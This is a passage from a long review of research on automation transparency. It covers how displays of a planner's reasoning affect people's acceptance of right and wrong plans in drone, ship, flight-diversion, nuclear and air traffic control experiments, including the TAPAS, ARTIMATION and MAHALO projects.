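There was no such gain on wrong plans. When the planner was 90 per cent reliable, people rejected 67 per cent of wrong plans with the medium display and 65 per cent with the high one. These rates are imprecise. At most 12 of the 120 missions contained a mistake, so one decision could change a participant's rate by eight points or more.

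With the high display, people rejected 76 per cent of wrong plans from the less reliable planner, compared with 65 per cent from the more reliable one. They probably checked a planner less when it had usually been right. People would still accept more wrong plans from the less reliable planner. If 35 of its plans in 100 are wrong and people reject 76 per cent of those, they accept about eight, compared with three or four for a planner with ten wrong plans in 100 and a 65 per cent rejection rate.

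*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested whether people check a planner's recommendations more carefully when they can see that it is unsure. The 131 students had a 25-second limit and a planner that was right 75 per cent of the time. About half of them saw a label on every recommendation, either "highly confident" (90 per cent) or "somewhat confident" (60 per cent). When the planner was only somewhat confident, these students took longer and rejected more wrong plans, but they also rejected more right ones. Overall, they judged plans no better than the students without labels.

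The two percentages make this less surprising. Even a "somewhat confident" planner is more likely to be right than wrong, so if accepting a wrong plan is as bad as rejecting a right one, someone who cannot check the plan should accept it. The label changes the best response only if accepting a wrong plan is between 1.5 and 9 times as bad as rejecting a right one. In an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), confidence information did help pilots deal with ice in flight, but the low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, so the pilots could do the opposite.

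### Better judgement or more agreement

If people accept more plans after seeing more reasons, they may be judging better or just agreeing more often. Sensitivity, d′, rises only if they judge better. A second measure, c, shows how readily people agree whether or not the plan is right:

c = −½ × [z(right plans accepted) + z(wrong plans accepted)]

A more negative c means a stronger tendency to agree. The table compares two hypothetical ways acceptance of right plans could rise from 80 to 90 per cent.

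| | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 35% | 1.23 | −0.23 |
| Better judgement | 90% | 35% | 1.67 | −0.45 |
| More agreement only | 90% | 52% | 1.23 | −0.67 |

In the 131-person experiment, the high-transparency display improved people's judgement as well as making them more likely to agree with the planner. Acceptance of right plans rose by 0.57 to 0.70 standard deviations, and sensitivity, the ability to tell right plans from wrong ones, rose by about a third of a standard deviation. Rejection of wrong plans stayed the same, whereas people who had only become more agreeable would have accepted far more wrong plans too. This pattern resembles the "better judgement" row.

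But this kind of better judgement wouldn't help an organisation that adds transparency to stop bad plans, such as those that would crash a drone. With 75 right plans and 25 wrong ones, people in the second row accept seven or eight more right plans than before and still accept about nine wrong ones. Accepting more right plans is useful if rejecting one delays a rescue.

Transparency can also make people's decisions worse. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* summarises a study by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) in which more transparency led people to agree with the planner more often, reject fewer wrong plans and become less able to tell right plans from wrong ones.

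A likely reason is that people treat a detailed display as a substitute for checking. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) recorded checks directly by giving participants a calculator that cost them money to use, and varied how much money depended on each decision. When more was at stake, people used the calculator more, reported a higher workload and rejected more of the wrong advice. With more transparency, they used the calculator less and high stakes no longer slowed them down, but their decisions were no more accurate. The benefit of transparency in this experiment was saved time and effort.

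The recommendation itself can also discourage scrutiny. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff and colleagues showed people three levels of supporting information (none, medium or high), each with and without a recommendation. People chose vehicles faster and more accurately with a recommendation, but were worse at telling whether the information was accurate. Without one, they seem to have examined the information more closely, yet having more of it did not significantly improve their choices. Removing the recommendation would therefore be a poor way to prevent uncritical agreement, at least in this task.

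None of these experiments shows exactly why participants accept wrong plans. They may not look at the part of the display that reveals the mistake, or they may look and not understand it. Gegoff and colleagues suggest tracking people's eyes, or making them uncover information piece by piece, to find out which. This matters to designers because better graphics can help people who misunderstand a display but may do little for people who don't look at it.

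### A reason that people could not use

*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) found that giving a reason for an automated aid's recommendation did not make people more accurate. Participants steered a ship on a screen with six others, one of which was hostile. The hostile ship either hunted the participant's ship by approaching it or shadowed it by copying its movements, while the other five followed their own courses. About a quarter of every ship's moves were random, so participants had to watch several moves before they could decide which ship was hostile. From the sixth move, the aid highlighted the ship it ranked as most likely to be hostile. Half of the participants also read a reason, for example that ship 2 had shadowed them in 13 of the last 15 moves.

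The analysis covered 126 people. The aid raised their accuracy by about 25 percentage points to 75 per cent, below the 87 per cent that the aid reached alone. The reason made no significant difference to accuracy, to the number of moves people made before deciding, or to how often they agreed with the aid. When the aid was wrong, 68 per cent of people's answers followed it without the reason and 74 per cent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. But trust rose from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale.

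People probably read the reason, because they paused longer between moves when it first appeared. Patton and colleagues suggest that the task took up too much working memory for people to use the reason. They also found that people who identified the right ship named its behaviour correctly 93 per cent of the time, so the reason mostly described what they could already see.

The type of reason may also matter. In the vehicle task, participants can check the planner's hazards against the map in front of them. In the ship task, participants could check a claim about the last 15 moves only by remembering how their own ship and the highlighted one had moved. The message also came from the same count that the aid used to choose a ship, so a wrong choice would still come with a supporting number. A trail behind each ship would probably be easier to check, but the experiment did not include one.

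People didn't learn the task from the aid, either. When the researchers took it away for the last two trials, people were less accurate than they had been before using it. Those who had seen reasons scored 50 per cent and the others 39 per cent, but with so few trials the difference was not significant.

### Pilots, navigators and reactor operators

NASA's Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner recommends where to divert an aircraft that can't land at its destination. It uses the weather, runway length, the state of the aircraft and other factors to estimate the risk of landing on runways within 200 nautical miles. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues asked 12 airline pilots to act as ground operators. In each of six scenarios, the pilots had to divert six aircraft under time pressure.

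The simplest display showed the recommended airport and runway. A second added the probability of landing on the first attempt, and a third also showed reasons for that estimate. With every display, pilots could look up the weather broadcasts and landing charts the planner relied on.

Pilots checked this material for 62 to 65 per cent of recommendations when they were not shown the probability, and for 28 to 44 per cent when they were. The probability apparently had the effect that the designers had hoped the explanation would have. Adding the reasons made no significant difference to checking, although pilots trusted the planner most when they had them.

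Showing the probability also affected whether pilots looked for alternatives. When an aircraft had a low-risk option, they explored other airports in 74 per cent of cases without the probability and in about 38 per cent with it. When the best option was risky, they explored others about three-quarters of the time, whichever display they used. The pilots seem to have believed the planner's estimate of the risk without being sure that it had found the best airport. This is sensible, since a planner can calculate the risk of each option correctly and still leave out something that would change which one is best.

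The paper's abstract lists greater agreement with the planner among the effects of transparency, but this effect was not statistically significant. More seriously, the planner always recommended the option it calculated to be best, and the researchers planted no wrong recommendations, so the study can't show whether pilots who checked less would have missed mistakes. If ten of 100 diversions had been wrong and pilots had checked low-risk aircraft at the rates above, about four wrong diversions would have gone unchecked without the probability displayed and about seven with it.

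In interviews, pilots mostly asked for fewer menus. They wanted the local weather to stay on the screen and the landing charts to appear with the recommendation. These changes would make the recommendation easier to check, which may be a better use of screen space than giving pilots more reasons to accept it without checking.

Ships' navigators face a similar problem when software proposes a course to avoid a collision. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe what a transparent version could show: the objects it has detected and their types, which of them pose a risk, and the possible manoeuvres with their effects on fuel use, time and safety. All this takes time to read while the ships keep moving. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* lists a later navigation experiment by van de Merwe and others (2024) among the studies with experts that have generally supported transparency.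 However, it also uses the experiment to warn about adding transparency when decisions are urgent.

Nuclear operators usually supervise automation while it runs and intervene when something goes wrong. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), by Skraaning and Jamieson, covers three experiments with licensed operators in a simulator of a whole plant. In two of them, displays showed what the automation was doing next to the components it controlled, such as pumps and valves. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that with these displays, operators responded faster to disturbances, noticed more deviations, achieved more of their goals and found the work less complex. Spoken messages that explained why equipment had failed, as well as what had failed, improved operators' situation awareness.

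The remaining experiment used an automated agent that started up the whole plant. Two extra displays showed its current step, planned actions, alerts and history. Operators with these displays did not report better awareness or lower workload than operators without them, and they noticed fewer deviations in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that watching both the agent and the plant was more than the operators could manage, and that the separate screens drew attention away from the plant. This experiment differed from the others in both the type of automation and where the information appeared, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered more. Still, information about automation clearly has a drawback when operators must look away from the process to read it.

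Hiding the automation can be much worse. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, discuss the software that pushed down the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Boeing left it out of the flight crew manual because it expected the software to work in the background. Faulty sensors triggered it before two fatal crashes, and the pilots fought a system whose actions they could not interpret. Electronic stability control in cars is also hidden from drivers, but it has saved many lives. Skraaning and colleagues conclude that designers should test whether to show or hide automation by trying it in realistic conditions, including the failures that would force a person to intervene.

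### What the reviews support

Van de Merwe and colleagues found 17 experiments published up to January 2021 that met their criteria. In the six where people responded to proposals, as in the vehicle and diversion tasks, transparency tended to improve their judgements without adding workload, but its effect on response time was mixed. The five experiments on supervising automation showed a moderate benefit overall. Results were unclear in the six where people only watched, partly because most of these experiments did not measure performance.

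The review compares the direction of results because many papers reported too little to calculate an average effect. A meta-analysis calculates that average, giving more precise studies more weight. Patton and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) as evidence that showing the automation's reasoning typically improves performance, especially when people respond to suggestions. But Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

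Both results can be correct. The analyses may include different experiments, and a failure to establish a benefit is not evidence that there is none. For example, if ten studies give an average gain of 0.3 standard deviations with a plausible range from −0.1 to 0.7, the true effect could be zero or fairly large.

Part of the variation probably arises because researchers use "transparency" to mean different things. Skraaning and colleagues note that interfaces built on the SAT model put different information at the same level, and that even designs from the laboratory that created the model are inconsistent. In the vehicle task, the high-transparency display shows how hazards affect each score. Patton and colleagues use "high transparency" for the automation's confidence in its advice, which the 131-person experiment treated as separate from transparency. Averaging results across such displays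 therefore gives little guidance on what any one of them should contain.

Average accuracy also depends mostly on how people handle correct plans, because a reliable planner offers few wrong ones. So a display can do well in a meta-analysis without helping people stop wrong plans.

Most of the evidence comes from people who don't do the job. Van de Merwe and colleagues found that 12 of the 17 experiments used non-experts, typically students or local residents. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Four experiments used experienced participants, but two of those tested ordinary drivers. Only the nuclear research and one experiment with airline pilots tested trained professionals. Professionals may notice mistakes that students miss, but they also have more to attend to besides the recommendation.

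The short tasks create another problem, because people in the vehicle experiments learn after every mission whether the planner was right, and they see many mistakes in one session. The 131 students each judged 200 missions in two hours, 50 of them with wrong recommendations. An operator who judges five plans a day from a planner that is right 99 per cent of the time would need about four years to see 50 wrong plans, and might not find out which ones were wrong.

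## Air traffic control: conflicts minutes ahead and traffic flow a day ahead

Unlike most of the vehicle experiments, the European project TAPAS (2022) tested two AI planners with people who do the job. One planner resolves conflicts between aircraft up to ten minutes ahead. The other delays some of the next day's flights so that no part of the airspace becomes too busy. Staff of ENAIRE, the Spanish air traffic service, tried each planner in a three-day simulation.

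Valle, Lema and colleagues describe both trials in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*. The staff worked at three levels of automation. At levels 1 and 2, a person initiates every action, with more help from the software at level 2. At level 3, the software acts by itself and the person monitors it.

### A conflict five minutes ahead

A controller must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two aircraft are in conflict when they are on course to break both limits at the same time. Every 30 seconds, the TAPAS planner receives new radar positions and flight plans and projects each aircraft's path 10 minutes ahead. The projection accounts for any deviation from the planned route.

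For two aircraft at the same altitude that fly straight at constant speed, the prediction needs only two lines. If r is the position of one aircraft relative to the other, and v is its relative velocity, then

time to closest approach = −(r · v) ÷ (v · v)

distance at closest approach = |r + v × time|

Suppose two aircraft are each flying at 8 nautical miles a minute (480 knots) towards the point where their routes cross. The eastbound aircraft is 40 miles from the crossing and the northbound one is 44 miles from it. The northbound aircraft is therefore 40 miles east and 44 miles south of the eastbound one, so its relative position is r = (40, −44) and its relative velocity is v = (−8, 8). They are closest after 672 ÷ 128 = 5.25 minutes, when they are 2.8 miles apart. They first come within 5 miles of each other after about 4.9 minutes.

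To resolve a conflict, the planner can change an aircraft's course by 10 or 20 degrees, its speed by 7 knots or its altitude by one flight level. It can also send the aircraft directly to a later point on its route. It learned to choose among these actions through reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulation and learns which ones bring the most reward. Papadopoulos, Bastas and colleagues describe the system as a group of agents, one for each flight, that resolve conflicts jointly. The training data covered a year of traffic around Barcelona, including the instructions human controllers gave.

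In the example, turning the eastbound aircraft at once would have these results:

| Instruction | Closest approach (nautical miles) |
|---|---|
| Turn left 20° | 13.1 |
| Turn left 10° | 8.0 |
| Continue | 2.8 (conflict) |
| Turn right 10° | 2.4 (conflict) |
| Turn right 20° | 7.5 |

Three of the four turns work. The TAPAS display lists the possible instructions, ranked by how likely they are to solve the problem.

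Valle and colleagues expected controllers to have too little time for explanations, so they gave the conflict planner no separate component for them and displayed the facts behind its advice instead. A table lists the aircraft, their altitudes, the limit they will break, when the conflict starts and ends, and when the aircraft are closest. It also lists any earlier instruction that caused the conflict. Red bars show the severity, which combines the share of the required separation that remains (57 per cent in the example) with how fast the aircraft are closing. Controllers can hide any column.

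The display shows the proposed action (SAT level 1) and the projected conflict (level 3). It shows little of the planner's reasoning (level 2), but a controller who reads that two aircraft will pass 2.8 miles apart already knows why one of them should turn.

### One solution and a few facts

In the conflict trial, controllers worked on one of two high-altitude sectors near Madrid, with recorded traffic from the summer of 2019 and a person playing the pilots. They understood the table quickly and needed little or no extra training. Most of its columns were unnecessary to them. They mainly wanted to know which flights were in conflict, how soon, how close they would come, the best solution, and when the aircraft should return to its planned route. For the example, this could be:

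> EAST12 and NORTH34: conflict in 4.9 minutes, closest 2.8 miles. Turn EAST12 left 10 degrees. Rejoin route in six minutes.

These 20 words take about five seconds to read at Brysbaert's average rate. Controllers also wanted to see one solution by default and be able to search for others.

The researchers first put the table on a second screen and later moved it into the radar display. Controllers found this very useful because they don't want to look away from the radar. A separate three-dimensional map of the conflict added little to what the radar already showed.

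They criticised the planner's advice more than its transparency. They wanted the planner to account for each aircraft's maximum altitude and to follow basic rules, such as choosing a descent for a flight that already plans to descend. Better explanations would not fix these gaps in the planner's knowledge. The problem is common in the field. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) notes that deep-learning systems often assume perfect information and aircraft that can manoeuvre without constraints.

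Controllers tended to accept an instruction they disagreed with if it resolved the conflict. Most said they had so little time during conflicts that more information would not necessarily have changed their understanding. Accepting such instructions may be good judgement, since several different turns can work, as in the example. Some of these acceptances may also be misuse, but Valle and colleagues do not report a misuse rate.

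Controllers considered levels 1 and 2 workable but disagreed about level 3. Many feared that people who only monitor would lose the skill to take over. Valle and colleagues tested takeovers by making the planner malfunction while it was acting alone, and in every run the controller noticed and resolved the remaining conflicts. They expected this result because the participants were well trained. A three-day trial can't show how well controllers would take over after years of mostly monitoring.

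### Delaying flights a day ahead

Flow managers balance traffic against capacity the day before the flights. Suppose a sector can handle 40 flights an hour and 48 plan to cross it between nine and ten o'clock. The TAPAS planner treats anything above 110 per cent of capacity as a hotspot, so it has to move at least four of these flights. It can hold them on the ground or keep them at a lower altitude. But a flight that leaves 20 minutes late will reach every later sector late too, and may create a new hotspot in one of them.

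Flow managers normally deal with one sector at a time and can change how the airspace is divided. The planner tries to remove all the hotspots together and keeps the sectors as they are. It simulates 24 hours in 10-minute steps. At each step, every flight acts as an agent that can add up to 10 minutes to its own delay, until the delay reaches a maximum.

The agents use a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. Training adjusts the network so that

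Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows, a′ is any action available there, and γ sets how much later rewards count. If the network estimates −12 for no extra delay, −7 for five minutes and −9 for ten, the flight takes five minutes. The three numbers determine the choice but give a flow manager no reason for it.

To provide reasons, the researchers trained a decision tree to imitate the network. The method is to run the network on many situations, record what it chooses in each, and fit a tree that makes the same choices from the same information. An invented tree for one flight might be:

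1. Does the flight cross a hotspot? If not, add no delay.
2. If it does, does it already have 20 minutes of delay? If so, add no more.
3. If it has less, add 10 minutes.

Anyone can follow such a tree from top to bottom. In TAPAS, the tree provided arguments for a flight's delay and counterarguments that would favour another choice, a form of contrastive explanation.

A tree explains the network only as well as it imitates it. One measure of this is fidelity:

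fidelity = situations in which both make the same choice ÷ situations compared

If the tree matched the network on 95 per cent of 2,000 decisions, it would explain 100 choices that the network did not make. Even when the two agree, the network may have based its choice on different information. If the tree matched the network perfectly, the organisation could run the tree instead. Imitation is therefore most useful when the network plans better than any readable tree but a tree can still match most of its choices.

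Another way to explain a Q-network is a saliency map, which measures how much the highest Q value would change if each input changed slightly:

saliency = ∂Q_max ÷ ∂s

Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, tried this on a simulated aircraft that had to fly around a circular no-fly zone. Near the zone, the most influential inputs were the coordinates of its centre. Closer to the destination, the distance to the destination became more influential. The zone never moved in the simulation, so the network could not learn what a change in its coordinates would mean. The strong influence of these coordinates is therefore weak evidence that the network had learned to treat the zone as an obstacle. The map also doesn't show which turns are safe, and Mehmeti and colleagues did not test it with controllers.

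### Totals first, with single flights on request

The TAPAS flow managers had their usual planning tool on one screen and a visual analysis tool on another. The analysis tool showed the delays and hotspots in the planner's solution and let managers compare two or more scenarios for the same flights. They could also open the decision tree for a single flight or follow the solution through every step of the simulation, which has 144 steps in 24 hours. The researchers used traffic over Madrid from some of the busiest days of 2019, which they had kept out of the training data.

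Managers found the tools useful and the explanations appropriate, although sometimes hard to reach. They would not use the step-by-step record during normal work, but thought it would probably help with training and certification. The planner presented its effects flight by flight, whereas managers think in sectors. They asked for totals, such as the number of flights affected and the delay saved, and wanted to trace a measure to the individual flights behind it.

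For the crowded sector in the example, a manager might first see that the plan delays four flights by 50 minutes in total and reduces demand from 48 to 44. If 50 minutes seems too much, the manager could open the list and find that one flight accounts for 30 of those minutes. The reasons for that flight's delay would be worth reading only at that point.

The planner solved everything together, which caused a problem at level 2, where managers decided whether to implement its solution. One solution could affect several sectors, and managers had to accept or reject it as a whole. A manager who disliked the delays in one sector could avoid them only by giving up the improvements elsewhere. More explanation would help managers understand this trade-off, but a planner that could recalculate without the measure they objected to would be more useful.

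Managers also wanted a guarantee that the planner would not favour particular airlines or countries. Explanations of single flights can't provide that guarantee. If one airline's flights wait 12 minutes on average and another's wait six, the pattern may be unfair even when every delay has a sensible reason. To check, someone has to compare delays across many days and allow for differences in where and when the airlines fly.

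### An opaque algorithm that managers already trusted

Flow managers considered level 3 feasible, with the planner acting by itself and giving few explanations, even though they have far more time to decide than controllers do. They pointed out that they already use an opaque algorithm, EUROCONTROL's CASA, which automatically assigns delays when they limit the traffic into a sector. Valle and colleagues report that managers can't see how CASA works but trust it because it resolves the imbalances.

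One reason is probably that managers see within a day or so whether the delays kept traffic within capacity, and they have seen this many times. A mistake also does limited harm, because controllers still separate the aircraft on the day.

CASA also does a narrower job than the TAPAS planner. A manager decides where and when to limit traffic, and CASA works out the delays that follow. The TAPAS planner finds the hotspots, chooses the measures and selects the flights. Trust in CASA is therefore limited evidence that managers would accept an equally opaque system that makes their decisions for them.

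Valle and colleagues conclude that users benefit more from seeing a solution's effect before deciding than from an explanation of how the software found it. People in both trials appreciated explanations while learning how the planner worked, but rarely consulted them afterwards. Trust came from repeated use, and Valle and colleagues warn that one bad failure could quickly destroy it. In *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, project coordinator José Manuel Cordero compares the planner's solutions to chess moves, some of which need no explanation and others a lot. He says that exhaustive explanations eventually become too complex to add anything.

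The project's publicity fits these results less well. *TAPAS*, a summary by the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the partnership that funded the work, describes controllers as needing a deeper understanding of the software's solutions than people in less safety-critical jobs. In the trials, however, controllers asked for the least explanation. Both can be true if controllers need to understand a solution well but can do so from their own expertise and a few facts about the conflict. They would then need little explanation from the planner during a conflict and more during training.

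### Two horizons and two jobs

TAPAS can't show how much of the difference between the trials was due to the time horizon, because almost everything else changed with it. According to CORDIS, the project deliberately chose cases that differed in time, function and safety criticality, which helped it explore a wide range of needs.

| | Conflict trial | Flow trial |
|---|---|---|
| Planning horizon | 10 minutes | The next day |
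| Job | Controller of one sector | Flow manager for many sectors |
| Main risk of a bad plan | Aircraft too close together | Delays and overloaded sectors |
| Planner's actions | Course, speed, altitude, direct routes | Ground delays, altitude limits |
| Transparency | Table of conflict facts, ranked instructions | Decision tree, scenario comparison, record of every step |
| What users wanted | One solution and a few facts | Totals, with details on request |

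The flow trial also came several months before the conflict trial, and its lessons influenced the design of the conflict display. By then the researchers had heard that users found some of the information excessive. The controllers said their short table was sufficient, but they never tried a decision tree, so their answers don't show that they would have found one useless.

A cleaner test would vary the decision time while keeping the job and the planner the same. For example, flow managers could judge the same delay plans with five minutes or an hour for each, with or without the decision tree. If researchers planted mistakes in some plans, they could measure whether the tree reduced misuse, and whether it did so only when managers had an hour.

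In TAPAS, most of the evidence came from questionnaires, debriefings and researchers watching over people's shoulders. Valle and colleagues themselves recommend more extensive measures of human performance. The prototypes were also at an early stage. CORDIS puts the project at technology readiness level 1 and partly level 2, on a scale where level 9 is a system proven in operation. Still, TAPAS provides experienced staff's judgements about which information they would use, and these are specific enough to guide a design.

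### Showing the space of safe solutions

Controllers in TAPAS wanted one solution first and alternatives on request. There are many possible headings and speeds, so a list is a slow way to present the alternatives. A solution space diagram shows them all at once. It marks the combinations of heading and speed that would bring a chosen aircraft too close to another and leaves the rest clear.

For the eastbound aircraft in the example, flying at its present speed, the diagram would mark every heading from about 4 degrees left to 15 degrees right of its course. The controller could see that a 10-degree left turn is safe but a 10-degree right turn isn't. The controller could also see how robust the advice is, because the left turn lies 6 degrees outside the marked range and a small heading error would not create a conflict.

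The ellipse that marks where a drone can fly on its remaining battery works in the same way. Drone B has reached the bridge by the northern route and taken its image, which leaves 18 minutes of battery. It must land with six, so it can fly another 12 km. In still air, it can pass through a point P and still land properly only if

distance from drone to P + distance from P to pad ≤ 12 km

The points that satisfy this condition form the ellipse, with the drone and the pad at its two foci. Any route that leaves the ellipse on the display is too long, but a route that stays inside can also be too long if it twists too much. Wind distorts the shape because the drone can't fly as far against it.

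*Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency* (Zou and Borst, 2026) calls this domain transparency. It shows the limits that apply to any plan, whether a person or an automated planner makes it. An explanation derived from the planner's calculation can repeat the planner's mistake, as the reason given in Patton and colleagues' ship experiment could. A solution space diagram doesn't depend on the planner's search, so it can show a safe turn that the search didn't cover. But it uses the same positions, speeds and forecasts as the planner, so errors in those can make both wrong.

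ARTIMATION, another European project on aircraft conflicts, tried a display that was closer to the planner's search. Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2022), in *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm*, used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate solutions and tends to keep the best. It scored each one by the duration of any conflict, the length of the flight paths and the number of instructions the controller would have to give. Nine controllers tried three displays during a one-hour simulation:

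- A "black box" showed only the chosen solution and its instructions.
- A heat map added the paths that the algorithm had explored, with safe areas in green and conflicts in red.
- A "storytelling" display showed the solution step by step, sometimes with a less efficient alternative and the last chance to act.

The heat map looks similar to a solution space diagram, but an area without colour may be one the algorithm did not explore. According to Zou and Borst, the controllers preferred the black box because of time pressure. They thought the other displays would be valuable in initial training, and that in real operations the extra information should stay hidden until someone asks for it. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a later test with 11 professional controllers and 10 students. The participants considered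 transparency more useful for planning and other tasks without urgent deadlines.

### What people open when the routing fails

At Delft University of Technology, Zou tested how people use such information while supervising drones around an airport. The 16 participants were university staff and students with a background in drones or aerospace, and none took part as a professional controller. Each supervised eight five-minute runs, with either eight drones and three crewed aircraft or 16 drones and four crewed aircraft. A planner rerouted the drones automatically, and participants could take control of any drone to keep it at least 1 km from crewed aircraft. In half the runs, the planner failed to find a safe route for one drone.

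Participants could switch eight kinds of information on and off, including the closest approach on the drone's current route, the area it could reach with its battery, the area the planner had explored, and a replay of the planner's search. They kept the closest approach on screen much of the time. During failures, they looked significantly longer at the reachable area and the explored area, but heavier traffic without a failure made no significant difference. They used the replay in only 8 of the 128 runs.

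When the routing failed, the cause was often a crewed aircraft that had just appeared. A message about it appeared in the corner of the screen, but participants often overlooked this and understood the failure only when they noticed the aircraft on the map. Zou suggests that highlighting such changes on the map may explain failures better than showing the details of the search. For drone B, the map would highlight the rescue helicopter as soon as it enters the northern corridor.

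Participants still used information about the search as a source of ideas. Informed RRT*, one of the two planners Zou compared, builds a branching tree by placing points at random and connecting those it can reach safely. If every branch to the left stopped at the aircraft's path and one to the right nearly passed it, a participant had a reason to try the right. The other planner, Zeta*-SIPP, searches a grid outwards from the direct route, and its display gave less guidance. Ten of the 16 participants preferred Informed RRT*. They also reported a significantly lower workload with it in the busy runs with a failure. The other six disliked its randomness or valued Zeta*-SIPP's ability to find the best route on its grid.

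Participants resolved the failure in 15 of 16 quiet runs with each planner. In the busy runs, they succeeded in 11 of 16 with the grid planner and 12 of 16 with the random one. Some repeatedly took control of the drone and handed it back, hoping the planner would find a route. Zou proposes that the planner keep checking for a route and notify the operator when it finds one, so that without a notification the operator knows it still hasn't. A preview of the effect of a heading change would also save people from issuing commands just to see what happens.

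Every participant had access to all eight kinds of information, so the experiment shows what people chose to look at but can't show how much the information improved their decisions. Their choices fit what professionals had asked for in TAPAS and in Zou and Borst's survey of 12 controllers and 12 drone experts. In the survey, controllers emphasised where aircraft would come too close and by how much. Drone experts also liked to see the probability of this, but one controller objected that "ATC does not control considering probability". More than a quarter of the controllers never wanted to see the algorithm's inner workings during operations.

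### Advice in the controller's own style

MAHALO, a third European project on aircraft conflicts, tested whether it matters more that controllers understand a planner or that the planner works as they do. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in two countries with 35 or 36 controllers (it gives both numbers). The researchers first recorded how each controller resolved conflicts and used the recordings to train a model of that person's style. They then varied the advice and the display.

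The advice followed the controller's own style, the average style of the group, or a calculated optimum. The basic display showed the advised heading and speed as a line. A more transparent display added a solution space diagram, and the most transparent one also included text giving the planner's aim and target separation.

Controllers differ in how much separation they prefer beyond the minimum. In the example of the crossing aircraft, turning the eastbound one left by 5 degrees gives 5.4 miles of separation, and turning it by 10 degrees gives 8.0. Both turns are safe, but one controller may prefer the smaller turn because it causes less delay, while another may prefer the larger margin. MAHALO found that controllers responded more positively to advice that matched their own preferred separation, but not to advice in the group's average style.

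Transparency had no overall effect on controllers' responses. Its effect depended on whether the planner's target separation matched the one they would have chosen. More transparent displays made a match easier to see, and controllers responded more positively when there was one. Cocchioni and colleagues warn that transparency can also lower acceptance, presumably when it reveals a difference that controllers would otherwise have missed.

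Cocchioni and colleagues report the greatest benefits from personalised advice with little transparency, and conclude that controllers do not need transparency as long as the system is doing the right thing. That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment measured how controllers responded to advice, and people readily accept advice that matches their habits, including bad ones. If a controller regularly leaves too little margin in strong winds, a planner trained on that controller may do so too, and the controller will probably see nothing wrong. Cocchioni and colleagues recognise part of this problem, and recommend checking personalised advice against independent performance targets and departing from a controller's preferences when a clearly better solution exists.

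Personalisation may also make the planner less useful as a check on the controller. A controller and a planner that work differently will sometimes disagree, which prompts the controller to check. A planner that imitates the controller will disagree less often, so its agreement is weaker evidence that the solution is good. Showing advice before the controller has decided, as the MAHALO guideline recommends, adds to this risk, because people in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment followed more faulty advice when they saw it before giving their own answer.

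For urgent conflicts, Cocchioni and colleagues reach nearly the same conclusion as TAPAS, that controllers generally want any workable solution and that the separation it aims for is enough information. They consider explanations most valuable when the planner and the controller disagree and the controller doesn't understand why. If the planner advises a 10-degree turn and the controller expected 5, the display needs to add only that the planner is aiming for 8 miles of separation. The controller can then accept the larger margin or reduce the turn, as the MAHALO menu allowed. Controllers generally appreciated being able to adjust the advice, reject it or move a different aircraft.

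## Questioning a plan before approving it

In the TAPAS trials, flow managers had to accept or reject the planner's solution as a whole. An operator with hours to decide can instead ask why the plan contains a particular step, propose a different one and have the planner calculate the consequences. The operator can also add a constraint or drop a goal and get a new plan. This is most useful when nobody can state every preference in advance. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) gives the example of a mission control centre where one plan has to satisfy researchers from several fields.

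### Six questions about a plan

In *Explainable Planning* (2017), Fox, Long and Magazzeni list six questions that people should be able to ask about a planner's decisions.

| Question | What a good answer shows |
|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | Which later step or goal depends on the action |
| Why didn't you do something else? | The alternative fails, or leads to a plan that is no better |
| Why is your plan more efficient, safer or cheaper than mine? | How both plans score on the same measure |
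| Why can't you do that? | Which condition the action lacks, or why it would put the goal out of reach |
| Why do I need to replan now? | What the plan depended on that is no longer true |
| Why don't I need to replan? | Why an unexpected event leaves the remaining steps valid |

The two questions about replanning come up while the plan is under way, when the operator may have little time. The other four suit a review before approval.

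An answer such as "Because it got me closer to the goal" may be true, but it is useless because it applies to nearly every action in every plan. Fox and colleagues treat a question as an attempt to learn something the questioner doesn't know, such as a link between two distant steps. In one of their examples, a planner for an electricity network reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon because demand will be too high to reconfigure the network during the evening peak.

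*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of what people ask about plans. Fifteen participants watched videos of plans in three settings and asked 168 questions, 157 of which began with "why". About 90 per cent of all the questions contrasted the plan with an alternative and fitted one of seven types. In the most common type, with 75 questions, participants asked why the plan used an action at all. In another 35, they asked why it used one action instead of another.

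These participants already knew the rules of each setting well. Krarup and colleagues describe a drilling project in which users first asked general questions to check that the planner's model was correct, then asked about specific actions once they trusted the model. The 90 per cent figure therefore probably applies to operators who are familiar with a planner, and new operators would ask more about how it works.

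### A contrastive explanation, step by step

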